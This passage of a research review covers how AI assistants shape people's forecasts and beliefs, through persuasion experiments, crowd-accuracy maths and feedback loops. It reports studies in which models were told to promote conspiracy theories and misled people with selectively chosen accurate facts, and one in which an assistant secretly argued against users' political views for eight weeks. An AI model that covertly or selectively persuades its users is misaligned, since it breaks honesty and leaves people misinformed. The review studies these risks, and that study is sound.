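The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. The film experiments used payment alone and produced a smaller improvement, though the questions and the sums paid were also different. If most of the improvement came from feedback, forecasters may benefit less, because they rarely get feedback quickly.

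Practice without feedback doesn't seem to teach people when to doubt an AI. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions without learning whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted less advice as the series went on, even though all of it was sound. The researchers attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment.

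General warnings about AI errors seem to have little effect. Colombatto and colleagues told all their participants that AI systems can make mistakes and that they should consider checking important information, much like the notices under many chatbots. People still overlooked gaps in the plans. The warning may have helped somewhat, since there was no unwarned group for comparison, but it wasn't enough. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the same reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgment just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone didn't reduce the effect either.

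Explanations of AI advice also have mixed effects. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This condition is easy to meet when the problem is a maze, but almost impossible to meet when it is forecasting next year's inflation rate.

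Asking people to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation works more reliably in one-off decisions, according to the same review. But three interventions of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. With a sycophantic assistant, committing first could backfire if the person then typed that judgment into the chat. Writing it down elsewhere and asking the assistant a neutral question would in principle be safer, but none of these experiments tested that.

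The assistant could also say "I don't know" more often. Wolczynski and colleagues compared an AI that advised on every decision with one that withheld advice on some and told users that it advised selectively. People who considered themselves experts became more willing to accept the advice they received, while others tended to become less willing. The researchers withheld advice at random, so better advice couldn't explain the result. An assistant that withheld advice when it was unsure would give fewer wrong answers. But the people who feel least knowledgeable, and may need its good answers most, might then trust those answers less.

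## How far AI conversations move beliefs, and toward what

An AI that changes people's minds can leave them better or worse informed. Most persuasion experiments can't show which, because they measure only how far people's opinions on policy move.

Conspiracy theories allow a more direct test, since most popular ones are false. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100%. Each person then talked to a version of GPT-4o that was instructed, at random, to argue for or against the theory.

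| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, with instructions to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

Someone who gives a false theory a 50% chance has a squared error of 0.25. If the standard model argues against the theory, an average shift lowers their estimate to about 37% and their error to 0.14. If it argues for the theory, an average shift raises their estimate to about 62% and their error to 0.38. The model is about equally persuasive in both cases, and OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference.

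The instruction to be accurate helped a lot. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. But promotion still raised belief, even though an automated fact-checker scored the model's claims under this instruction at 90 out of 100 when it promoted theories and 91 when it opposed them. The model could mislead with accurate claims by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

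People also rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory, and their trust in AI rose more. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, after the researchers had told people the AI had misled them, which rarely happens in ordinary use.

### Why more claims persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. They had 19 models try to change the views of 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

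Additional training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. In the most effective training method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. With this method, a small open model shifted people's views by about 9 points, up from about 6. The most effective prompt was an instruction to supply facts and evidence. It shifted views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

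The methods that worked best also led models to make more factual claims. With the facts prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other prompts. The share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a side effect of asking the model for so many facts. This is still bad for users, who hear more false claims and are more likely to be convinced.

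A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, had paid time to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift in attitudes, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
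| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | About 14 points |

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Limiting the AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The researchers changed speed and length together, so this test alone can't show that the number of claims made the difference. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

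The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This is worrying for calibration because it suggests that people give more weight to arguments that contain more information, whether or not it is right. It fits the earlier finding that longer explanations raise confidence without helping readers spot wrong answers.

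When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A shift that fades within months can still matter a week before an election, but it matters less for a belief about next year unless the person keeps going back to the same assistant.

### When the arguments correct people

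The best-known evidence that AI can improve beliefs is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%. The effect was still there two months later.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why this works by removing possible causes one at a time. In their first experiment, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. The effect was about as large when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the AI's replies. Only removing the evidence and reasoned arguments clearly weakened the effect, to 3.8 points.

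The shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims but still lowered conspiracy belief by 13.8 points, so more information isn't always more persuasive. Perhaps a few facts that answer someone's actual reasons are enough to weaken a conspiracy belief, whereas a single fact rarely settles a policy debate. However, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in persuasiveness between shorter and longer replies.

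In a second experiment with GPT-5.2, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a fall of 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated. If someone moves from 80% to 66% on a false claim, their squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.44, but they still think the claim is probably true. Among people who started above 50%, 23% ended below it.

In these experiments the AI always argued against the theory. This makes people's beliefs more accurate if the theory is false, but the experiments didn't test whether the AI would also talk people out of a true one. To improve public beliefs, an assistant has to move people toward the truth as well as be persuasive.

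The evidence closest to uncertain events comes from Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second all held some conspiratorial view of the event. Talking to the AI reduced belief in their theory by about 7 points more than a chat on another subject did, and about 6 points more than reading a list of the known facts did.

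Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, so the AI had few facts to offer. Compared with conversations about older conspiracy theories, it spent more time pointing out what was still unknown, asking questions and recommending credible sources. People's trust in the official explanation did not clearly rise, perhaps because there wasn't one yet. They became less sure of an unsupported story without becoming more sure of another, which is how a well-calibrated person should respond when little is known. But the researchers studied disputed explanations of past events and did not collect forecasts.

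Most people who look up politics with a chatbot would probably otherwise use a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared the two in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They had 1,147 UK residents research two of four political topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, and the chatbot users finished 6–10% faster.

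The title slightly overstates the result. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but the interval extends past that range on both sides. Chatbots could still be somewhat better or worse than search, though the result is evidence against their being much worse.

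In a further experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with its users made no difference to average knowledge. But the persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, and the agreeable one supported whatever the user already believed, so shifts toward and away from the truth could have cancelled out in the average.

Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, analyzed 397 political conversations between 152 people and a chatbot. When the chatbot's replies contained more explanation, people's confidence tended to rise more, and how much they reflected on the subject accounted for only part of this link. Their knowledge rose only to the extent that they engaged with the material themselves. These are correlations from a small sample, but they suggest that reading explanations passively could make people overconfident.

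### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

In nearly all of these experiments, people were paid to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the topics themselves. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, recruited registered voters in three US states, and gave them four weeks to get used to the assistant. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

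Three groups of people used an AI assistant for eight weeks. In one group, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against each person's view.

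| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and on the last measure it wasn't distinguishable at all.

One reason is that many people never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it relates to jobs, money and AI, and they expected nearly everyone to encounter it. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% of the group had still never seen the subject mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations.

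Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, though. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations, still only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. So low exposure roughly halved the covert effect, and the remaining fivefold difference must have other causes. The covert arguments were brief asides, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Some of their effect had probably also faded by the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the overt effect immediately.

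People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

Other records also suggest that assistants seldom get a chance to argue with people about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. When people bring up politics, they mostly want practical help. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that looking for information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages.

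This is good evidence that an assistant can't easily change people's views on a subject they didn't ask about, but it doesn't show what happens when they do ask. Someone who asks whether a recession is coming gets a whole reply about recessions, so too little exposure is no longer a problem. In a side test closer to that situation, the same project paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favored it. Their attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later.

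The main experiment also measured a policy opinion rather than a belief about events, and it tested deliberate persuasion. An assistant can mislead people about the future unintentionally, for example by giving too much weight to whatever is in the news.

### Whether a warning helps

A short warning can make people harder for AI to persuade. Orchinik and Rand tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). They told some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their political views. The warning reduced the shift in participants' views by 48%. Adding which side the model would argue for made no clear difference.

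Labels that only identify the author seem to have much less effect. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which policy messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and labelling them as AI-written had no significant effect. This may be because such a label doesn't give readers a reason to distrust the argument.

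Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also made people less willing to accept true claims. General trust in AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, which could easily be chance, but people could report the same trust and still discount good advice. Other evidence is mixed. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not clearly weaken its corrections, though the notice didn't mention bias or selective evidence. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025) found that information about generative AI made people find news less believable. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, the group that grew more skeptical of the model had worse Brier scores.

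Suppose a warning halves the weight people give to all advice, from 0.4 to 0.2. Under the earlier formula for taking advice, the warning reduces a person's final squared error from 84 to 76 if they have the worst adviser in the earlier example, whose error is three times their own. It raises their final error from 41 to 65 if they have the best adviser, whose error is a third of their own. A warning that made people doubt all advice equally would therefore do more harm than good if most of the advice they got was sound.

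## What happens to a crowd's accuracy when its members share one adviser

An assistant can make nearly everyone in a crowd more accurate and still make the crowd's average forecast less accurate. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person, and people who rely on the same assistant have fewer of those.

### How many independent people a crowd is worth

Suppose $N$ people forecast the same event. Each person's error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two people have correlation $r$. The variance of their average adds up $N$ individual variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances of size $rv$:

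$$\text{Var(average)} = \frac{Nv + N(N-1)rv}{N^2} = v\left[\frac{1-r}{N} + r\right]$$

Adding people shrinks the first term toward zero but does nothing to the second. If the errors were independent, $n$ people would have an average with variance $v/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people the crowd is worth:

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

| Correlation between people's errors | 10 people | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
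|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |

Averaging the estimates of a million people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 is only about as accurate as averaging those of ten independent people. Correlated errors limited the accuracy of real crowds long before AI. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, notes that in large datasets of professional forecasts, the plain average or median is often only modestly better than a randomly chosen forecaster.

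### A thousand people and one assistant

We measure a person's error from the best available probability, the one that someone with all the existing evidence would give. If that probability is 65% and the person says 85%, the error is 0.20, which adds its square, 0.04, to their expected Brier score.

Suppose a thousand people have private errors with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.20 and a shared error with an SD of 0.05, perhaps because they read the same news. Each person's mean squared error is 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.0425. Averaging their estimates nearly eliminates the private errors, which leaves a mean squared error of about 0.0025. The average is then about as accurate as that of 17 people whose errors are the same size but fully independent.

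Now everyone consults one assistant, whose error has an SD of 0.10 and is unrelated to theirs, and gives it a weight of 0.8:

$$\text{individual: } 0.2^2 \times 0.0425 + 0.8^2 \times 0.01 = 0.0081$$

$$\text{crowd: } 0.2^2 \times 0.0025 + 0.8^2 \times 0.01 = 0.0065$$

The typical person's error falls by about four-fifths, while the crowd's error more than doubles. Combining the thousand people's estimates now reduces error only about as much as combining 1.2 independent estimates would.

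The people in this example give the adviser almost exactly the weight that minimizes their own error, which is 0.81. The weight that minimizes the crowd's error is only 0.20.

| Weight on the assistant | Individual error | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0425 | 0.0025 |
| 0.2 | 0.0276 | 0.0020 |
| 0.4 | 0.0169 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8 | 0.0081 | 0.0065 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

In general, taking advice with weight $w$ makes the crowd more accurate only if the adviser's mean squared error is less than $(2-w)/w$ times the crowd's own. At a weight of 0.8, the assistant's SD must be below about 0.062. At 0.4, roughly the average weight in the city-management game described earlier, the limit is about 0.10, so this assistant would leave the crowd about as accurate as before. The risk of making the crowd less accurate therefore grows as people rely more heavily on assistants.

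An assistant makes people's estimates equally similar whether it is accurate or inaccurate. When people give its advice a weight of 0.8, the standard deviation of their estimates falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The crowd's error rises to 0.0065 if the standard deviation of the assistant's error is 0.10, but falls to 0.0007 if it is 0.03.

Having several assistants would help if their errors differed. If people split evenly among three assistants with unrelated errors, each with an SD of 0.10, the crowd's error would be 0.0022, slightly lower than with no assistant. The overlap between real models' errors therefore matters as much as their accuracy. An assistant that draws on the same news as its users would do more harm than in the example, because its error would tend to be in the same direction as the error they already share.

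The numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests which side of the limit AI falls on. On tournament questions, the best forecasting systems are about as accurate as superforecasters, whose median forecast was better than the general public's. A public that copied those systems would probably become more accurate as a crowd too. Nobody has made the comparison for the everyday answers of chat assistants.

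### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

In the earlier example, when two well-calibrated people with separate evidence both said 70%, the event happened 84% of the time. If more people say 70%, the plain average stays the same but the event becomes more likely. Starting from 50%, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the event happens 93% of the time if three people agree and almost 99% if five do.

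If all five people got their 70% from the same report, the evidence counts only once, and 70% is the right answer.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities is a partial remedy, which Douven describes as the standard recommendation when judgments are well calibrated and independent given the outcome. For forecasts of 60% and 95%, this gives 84% instead of 77.5%. But five forecasts of 70% still average to 70%, so an analyst who thinks they rest on separate evidence has to move the result further from 50%.

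A shared assistant removes the reason for moving a crowd's average forecast further from 50%. Suppose two people stop using their separate evidence and copy an assistant that says 70% and is right 70% of the time. Their average becomes perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score worsens from 0.193 to 0.21 because it no longer draws on two sources. A crowd's calibration can therefore improve while its accuracy falls. An analyst who still adjusts the average to 84%, which would have been right when two people with separate evidence both said 70%, now makes it overconfident.

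### What happens when people see each other's estimates

The crowd's accuracy depends on two things, how wrong its members are and how much they differ. For any set of forecasts,

$$\text{crowd's squared error} = \text{average individual squared error} - \text{variance of the forecasts}.$$

In the example of the thousand people, average individual error minus disagreement is 0.0425 − 0.0400 = 0.0025 before they consult the assistant and 0.0081 − 0.0016 = 0.0065 afterward. The crowd's error rises because disagreement falls by more than individual error does.

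Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how social influence affects a crowd's estimates in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011). In Zurich, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six questions about geography, immigration and crime in Switzerland, five times each. Between rounds, they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates for some questions, and nothing for others. They earned money for accurate estimates, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

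Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the differences between estimates without significantly reducing the group's collective error. It also made people more confident. By the equation above, if the variance fell and the collective error stayed about the same, the average individual must have become more accurate. The result therefore seems less serious than the failure of the crowd's wisdom that Lorenz and colleagues describe. Some of the extra confidence was justified for each person, but an outsider would not have been justified in taking the narrow range of answers as a sign that the group was right.

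Other experiments had different results. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) questions the finding and cites earlier work in which statistical feedback or other people's arguments made estimates more accurate. In an experiment described in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, groups with evenly spread influence became more accurate over time, while groups with a dominant member were more likely to become less accurate.

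*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) explains much of the conflict by reanalyzing four experiments with 2,885 people. Concentrated influence made groups less accurate when the first guesses were spread fairly evenly around a center. It made them more accurate when a few guesses were enormously too high, as often happens with questions about quantities. Those few guesses pull a plain average far too high, and a central person chosen at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

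This fits the 2023 forecasting experiment, where the biased assistant improved the group's median only when the Bitcoin question was included. A probability must lie between 0 and 100%, so it can't be wrong by orders of magnitude in this way. A shared adviser therefore probably helps a crowd less in forecasting whether something will happen than in estimating a quantity.

### When one source keeps its influence

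In a large crowd, each person normally has little influence, and Golub and Jackson (2010) show in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that the crowd's accuracy depends on this. In their model, people start with independent, unbiased estimates and then repeatedly update to a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to. Everyone eventually agrees on a final belief, which is a weighted average of the starting estimates. As the crowd grows, this final belief converges on the truth if and only if the largest weight on any one person's starting estimate shrinks to zero.

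An assistant that everyone consults breaks this condition. Suppose each person divides their attention equally among ten friends and the assistant, and the assistant learns equally from everyone. Influence in such a network is proportional to the number of connections. Each of the $n$ people has 11 connections and the assistant has $n$, so the assistant's share of the influence is $n/(11n + n)$, or one-twelfth, however large the crowd is, and its error never averages out.

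That may do little harm, because one-twelfth of an error with an SD of 0.10 is less than one percentage point. Golub and Jackson ask whether a crowd becomes perfectly accurate as it grows, which is a much stricter test than whether it is better off with the assistant. The result is much worse if the assistant learns nothing from people. Everyone in the model then ends up with exactly the assistant's estimate, because people keep averaging and never return to their own evidence.

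Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show how a shared signal can do harm even if everyone uses it rationally. People in their model want to be right, but also want to act like everyone else, as an investor might. Each sees a public signal with precision $\alpha$ (one divided by its error variance) and a private one with precision $\beta$. If $\gamma$ is the importance of matching others, the weight a person gives the public signal is

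$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta(1-\gamma)}.$$

If the public and private signals are equally precise and people care only about being right, they give each a weight of 0.5. If they care equally about matching others, they give the public signal a weight of 0.67, because it also helps them predict what others will do. Any error in the public signal then has a disproportionate effect.

A slightly more precise public signal makes people less accurate on average when $\alpha < (2\gamma-1)(1-\gamma)\beta$. The factor multiplying $\beta$ is never more than one-eighth, so this can happen only if people's private information is at least eight times as precise as the public signal. An assistant that forecasts better than most of its users is far from meeting this condition. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argues on similar grounds that more public information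 is good except in very special circumstances.

But the objection doesn't apply to the accuracy of the average. Morris and Shin also find that an authority that cares only about the average action would want members of a large crowd to rely mostly on their private signals, whose errors cancel out. The weights of 0.81 and 0.20 in the example of the thousand people show the same conflict. They add that when private information takes money or effort to collect, people have less reason to collect it if they give it little weight. Someone who expects to follow the assistant anyway may stop reading the news, and then they provide less new information for the assistant to use.

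### When the advice comes back

Suppose an assistant gives a ceasefire a 60% chance of lasting. Some users repeat the figure online, a columnist who asked the same assistant agrees, and a few traders bet accordingly, which moves the market price toward 60%. The next time someone asks, the assistant searches the web and finds posts, a column and a market price in line with its forecast. All three repeat the assistant's own estimate, though they look like separate confirmations of it.

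Some AI-written text that could feed such a loop already exists. In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance*, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran an AI detector on articles from the investing site Seeking Alpha. The average estimated probability that AI had written an article rose from almost zero in November 2022 to a peak of 13.7% in late 2023. The site then began to discourage such articles.

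*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model of repeated averaging to include an AI that learns from people.

1. At the start, each person gets one unbiased but noisy signal about some quantity. No new information arrives after that, so the best possible estimate is the plain average of all the signals.
2. In each period, people average the beliefs of those they listen to, using weights that never change.
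3. The AI computes $m(t)$, an average of people's current beliefs weighted by how much of its training data comes from each of them. It then updates its output: $a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\,m(t)$. A low $\rho$ means fast updating.
4. Each person $i$ gives the AI's output a weight of $\beta_i$ and the people they listen to a weight of $1-\beta_i$.

Everyone ends up with the same belief, with or without the AI. The question is how far that belief lies from the best possible estimate.

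Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group, and people are ten times as likely to be connected to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other group. The majority's signals should count for 67% of the final belief. Without AI they count for 78%, because people repeat majority views more. The table applies the paper's formula to three cases, with $\rho$ set to 0.1 for the fast AI and 0.9 for the slow one.

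| Training data and reliance on the AI | Majority's share, fast AI | Majority's share, slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data in proportion to group size; both groups give the AI a weight of 0.5 | 69% | 67% |
| Data in proportion to group size; majority gives it 0.1, minority 0.9 | 83% | 74% |
| 90% of data from the majority; both groups give it 0.5 | 87% | 89% |

In the first case, the AI corrects most of the distortion at either speed. In the second, the minority gives up its own views for those of an AI that learns mostly from the majority. The result is worse with a fast AI than with no AI, but a slow AI still helps because its output retains more of the original signals. In the third case, the training data are so lopsided that the AI does harm at either speed.

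Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They look for training weights that improve on having no AI, however much each group relies on it and across a range of segregation between the groups. If the AI updates slowly enough, a range of weights works. If it updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no weights guarantee an improvement across all these conditions, though a fast AI can still help in particular circumstances, as the first case shows.

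The advantage of slow updating depends heavily on the model's assumption that no new information arrives. Under that assumption, an old output is valuable because it reflects signals from before people began repeating each other. A real assistant that updated slowly would miss new evidence, such as last week's inflation figures. When advising on uncertain events, an assistant needs to absorb new evidence quickly without absorbing repetitions of its own answers, and this model can't separate the two.

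The paper also considers specialized AIs, each of which learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic. These AIs always make beliefs more accurate than they would be with no AI, and replacing them with a single general AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. Both results assume that someone knows which group is well informed, and that is much easier to know for local health problems than for the next election.

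### How recycled beliefs turn into confidence

Beliefs in that model are single numbers, so it can't show whether people become too sure of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models confidence directly. An assistant and $n$ users repeatedly measure some quantity. In each round, the users combine their own evidence with the assistant's stated belief, and the assistant combines its evidence with theirs. The users mistakenly treat the assistant as an independent source, even though its belief already includes their own.

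Let $\lambda_H$ be the fraction of the assistant's stated precision that each user accepts, and $\lambda_A$ the fraction of each user's precision that the assistant accepts. If the assistant starts with one unit of precision, each user adds $\lambda_H$ units to their own belief. The assistant then takes $\lambda_A\lambda_H$ units back from each of $n$ users, so the original unit returns as

$$n\,\lambda_A\lambda_H.$$

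If this value is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Errors in the early evidence then become permanent, and the probability that beliefs ever converge on the truth is zero. If the value is 1 or less, everyone eventually learns the truth. With 100 users, the value exceeds 1 when both fractions are slightly above 0.1.

With 100 million users, both weights would need to be only slightly above 0.0001 for beliefs to go permanently wrong. That low threshold assumes the assistant treats every additional user as additional evidence. If it treated the whole public as one source, with $\lambda_A = 1/n$, beliefs would go permanently wrong only if users gave the assistant's claims more than full credit. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. The model therefore shows how a loop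 could lock in a false belief, but not that real assistants are above the threshold.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in messages from about 167,000 users of a ChatGPT mirror site. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed heavy users individually, the decline after updates was statistically significant on only two of six measures. The measures also track what people wrote about, which may change without any change in what they believe.

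Some researchers fear a broader "knowledge collapse", in which people get their information through AI and gradually lose access to less common facts and views. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested part of this by counting the distinct claims in 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics. The variety of claims has risen substantially over three years of model releases, whereas a feedback loop that narrowed information would have reduced it. But every system offered less variety than the top 40 pages of a Google search. Letting models draw on search results increased variety, and larger models produced less variety than smaller ones.

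This is only indirect evidence about forecasts. Wright and colleagues measured what models say about known subjects, not what users come to believe, and a wider variety of claims may include more false ones. Forecasts also have a protection that beliefs about history or politics often lack, because the ceasefire eventually holds or collapses and the outcome breaks the loop. That protection is weak for events decades away, and for one-off events it comes too late to help anyone who has already acted.

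### Whether people will discount recycled advice

People who know that a thousand forecasts came from one assistant can count them as one. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) studies what happens if everyone reasons this way. In its setup, people choose in turn between two options, such as calling a stock good or bad, and see what earlier people chose but not why. Some rely on the same AI signal, while the rest have independent signals. Everyone knows how common AI use is and how accurate each kind of signal is.

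People who choose later discount a run of identical choices, since it may reflect one AI signal repeated many times. If the AI is less accurate than an independent person and few people use it, this discounting can make the crowd more accurate under one tie-breaking rule, because people keep using their own signals for longer. If more than half use it, the crowd is more likely to settle on the wrong answer than without AI, even though everyone knows that matching choices may come from the same signal.

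If the AI is accurate enough, the crowd eventually follows it and is wrong exactly as often as the AI is. When independent signals are right 70% of the time, this happens if the AI is right more than 84.5% of the time. Wang describes this as the disappearance of the wisdom of the crowd. The crowd is still better off than it would be without the AI, when it would settle on the right answer 84.5% of the time if undecided people followed their own signals. When the AI's accuracy is between 70% and 84.5%, a more accurate AI can make the crowd less accurate.

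Real people know much less than the people in this model. Some evidence suggests that they discount repetition when they can see it. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* cites several studies in which people gave more weight to advice from those who formed their opinions independently. But Golub and Jackson cite experiments in which people in networks of only three did less well at judging repeated information and information of uncertain origin. AI advice is usually both repeated and of uncertain origin by the time it reaches other people. A friend or columnist who says the ceasefire will probably hold may not mention having asked an assistant.

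Someone who knows what the assistant said and how much weight people gave it can correct the crowd forecast afterward. If people give the assistant a weight of $w$, then

$$\text{average of people's own views} = \frac{\text{survey average} - w \times \text{assistant's forecast}}{1-w}.$$

Suppose survey respondents give the ceasefire a 66% chance on average, the assistant's forecast is 70%, and $w$ is 0.8. People's own views must then have averaged 50%. Giving the assistant a weight of 0.2 and people's own views a weight of 0.8, which suits the crowd in the example of the thousand people, produces a combined forecast of 54%. This correction depends heavily on $w$. If $w$ were really 0.7, the same survey would imply that people's own views averaged 57%. If people adopted the assistant's forecast completely, their answers would reveal nothing about their own views.

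## Whether AI models make the same errors and human opinion is converging on them

In the example of the thousand people, relying on one assistant made the crowd much less accurate, but splitting the same reliance among three assistants with unrelated errors did no harm. Companies train real assistants on much of the same text, so the assistants' errors may be related. People may also have begun to share those errors. Spiro (2026) tested both possibilities in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*.

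### Three models and 568 questions

Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which had resolved between 2019 and 2025, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models received each question's title and background and replied with a single probability. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 80% for something that didn't happen is an error of +0.8.

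The three models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. They were also much less accurate than the Metaculus crowd, with Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 against 0.084.

Some of the outcomes were probably in the models' training data. On 27% of the questions, all three models gave the correct outcome a probability near 100%. The average correlation without those questions was 0.78, so training on the outcomes doesn't explain the result.

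With a correlation of 0.77, the formula for the effective size of a crowd gives

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} = 1.18.$$

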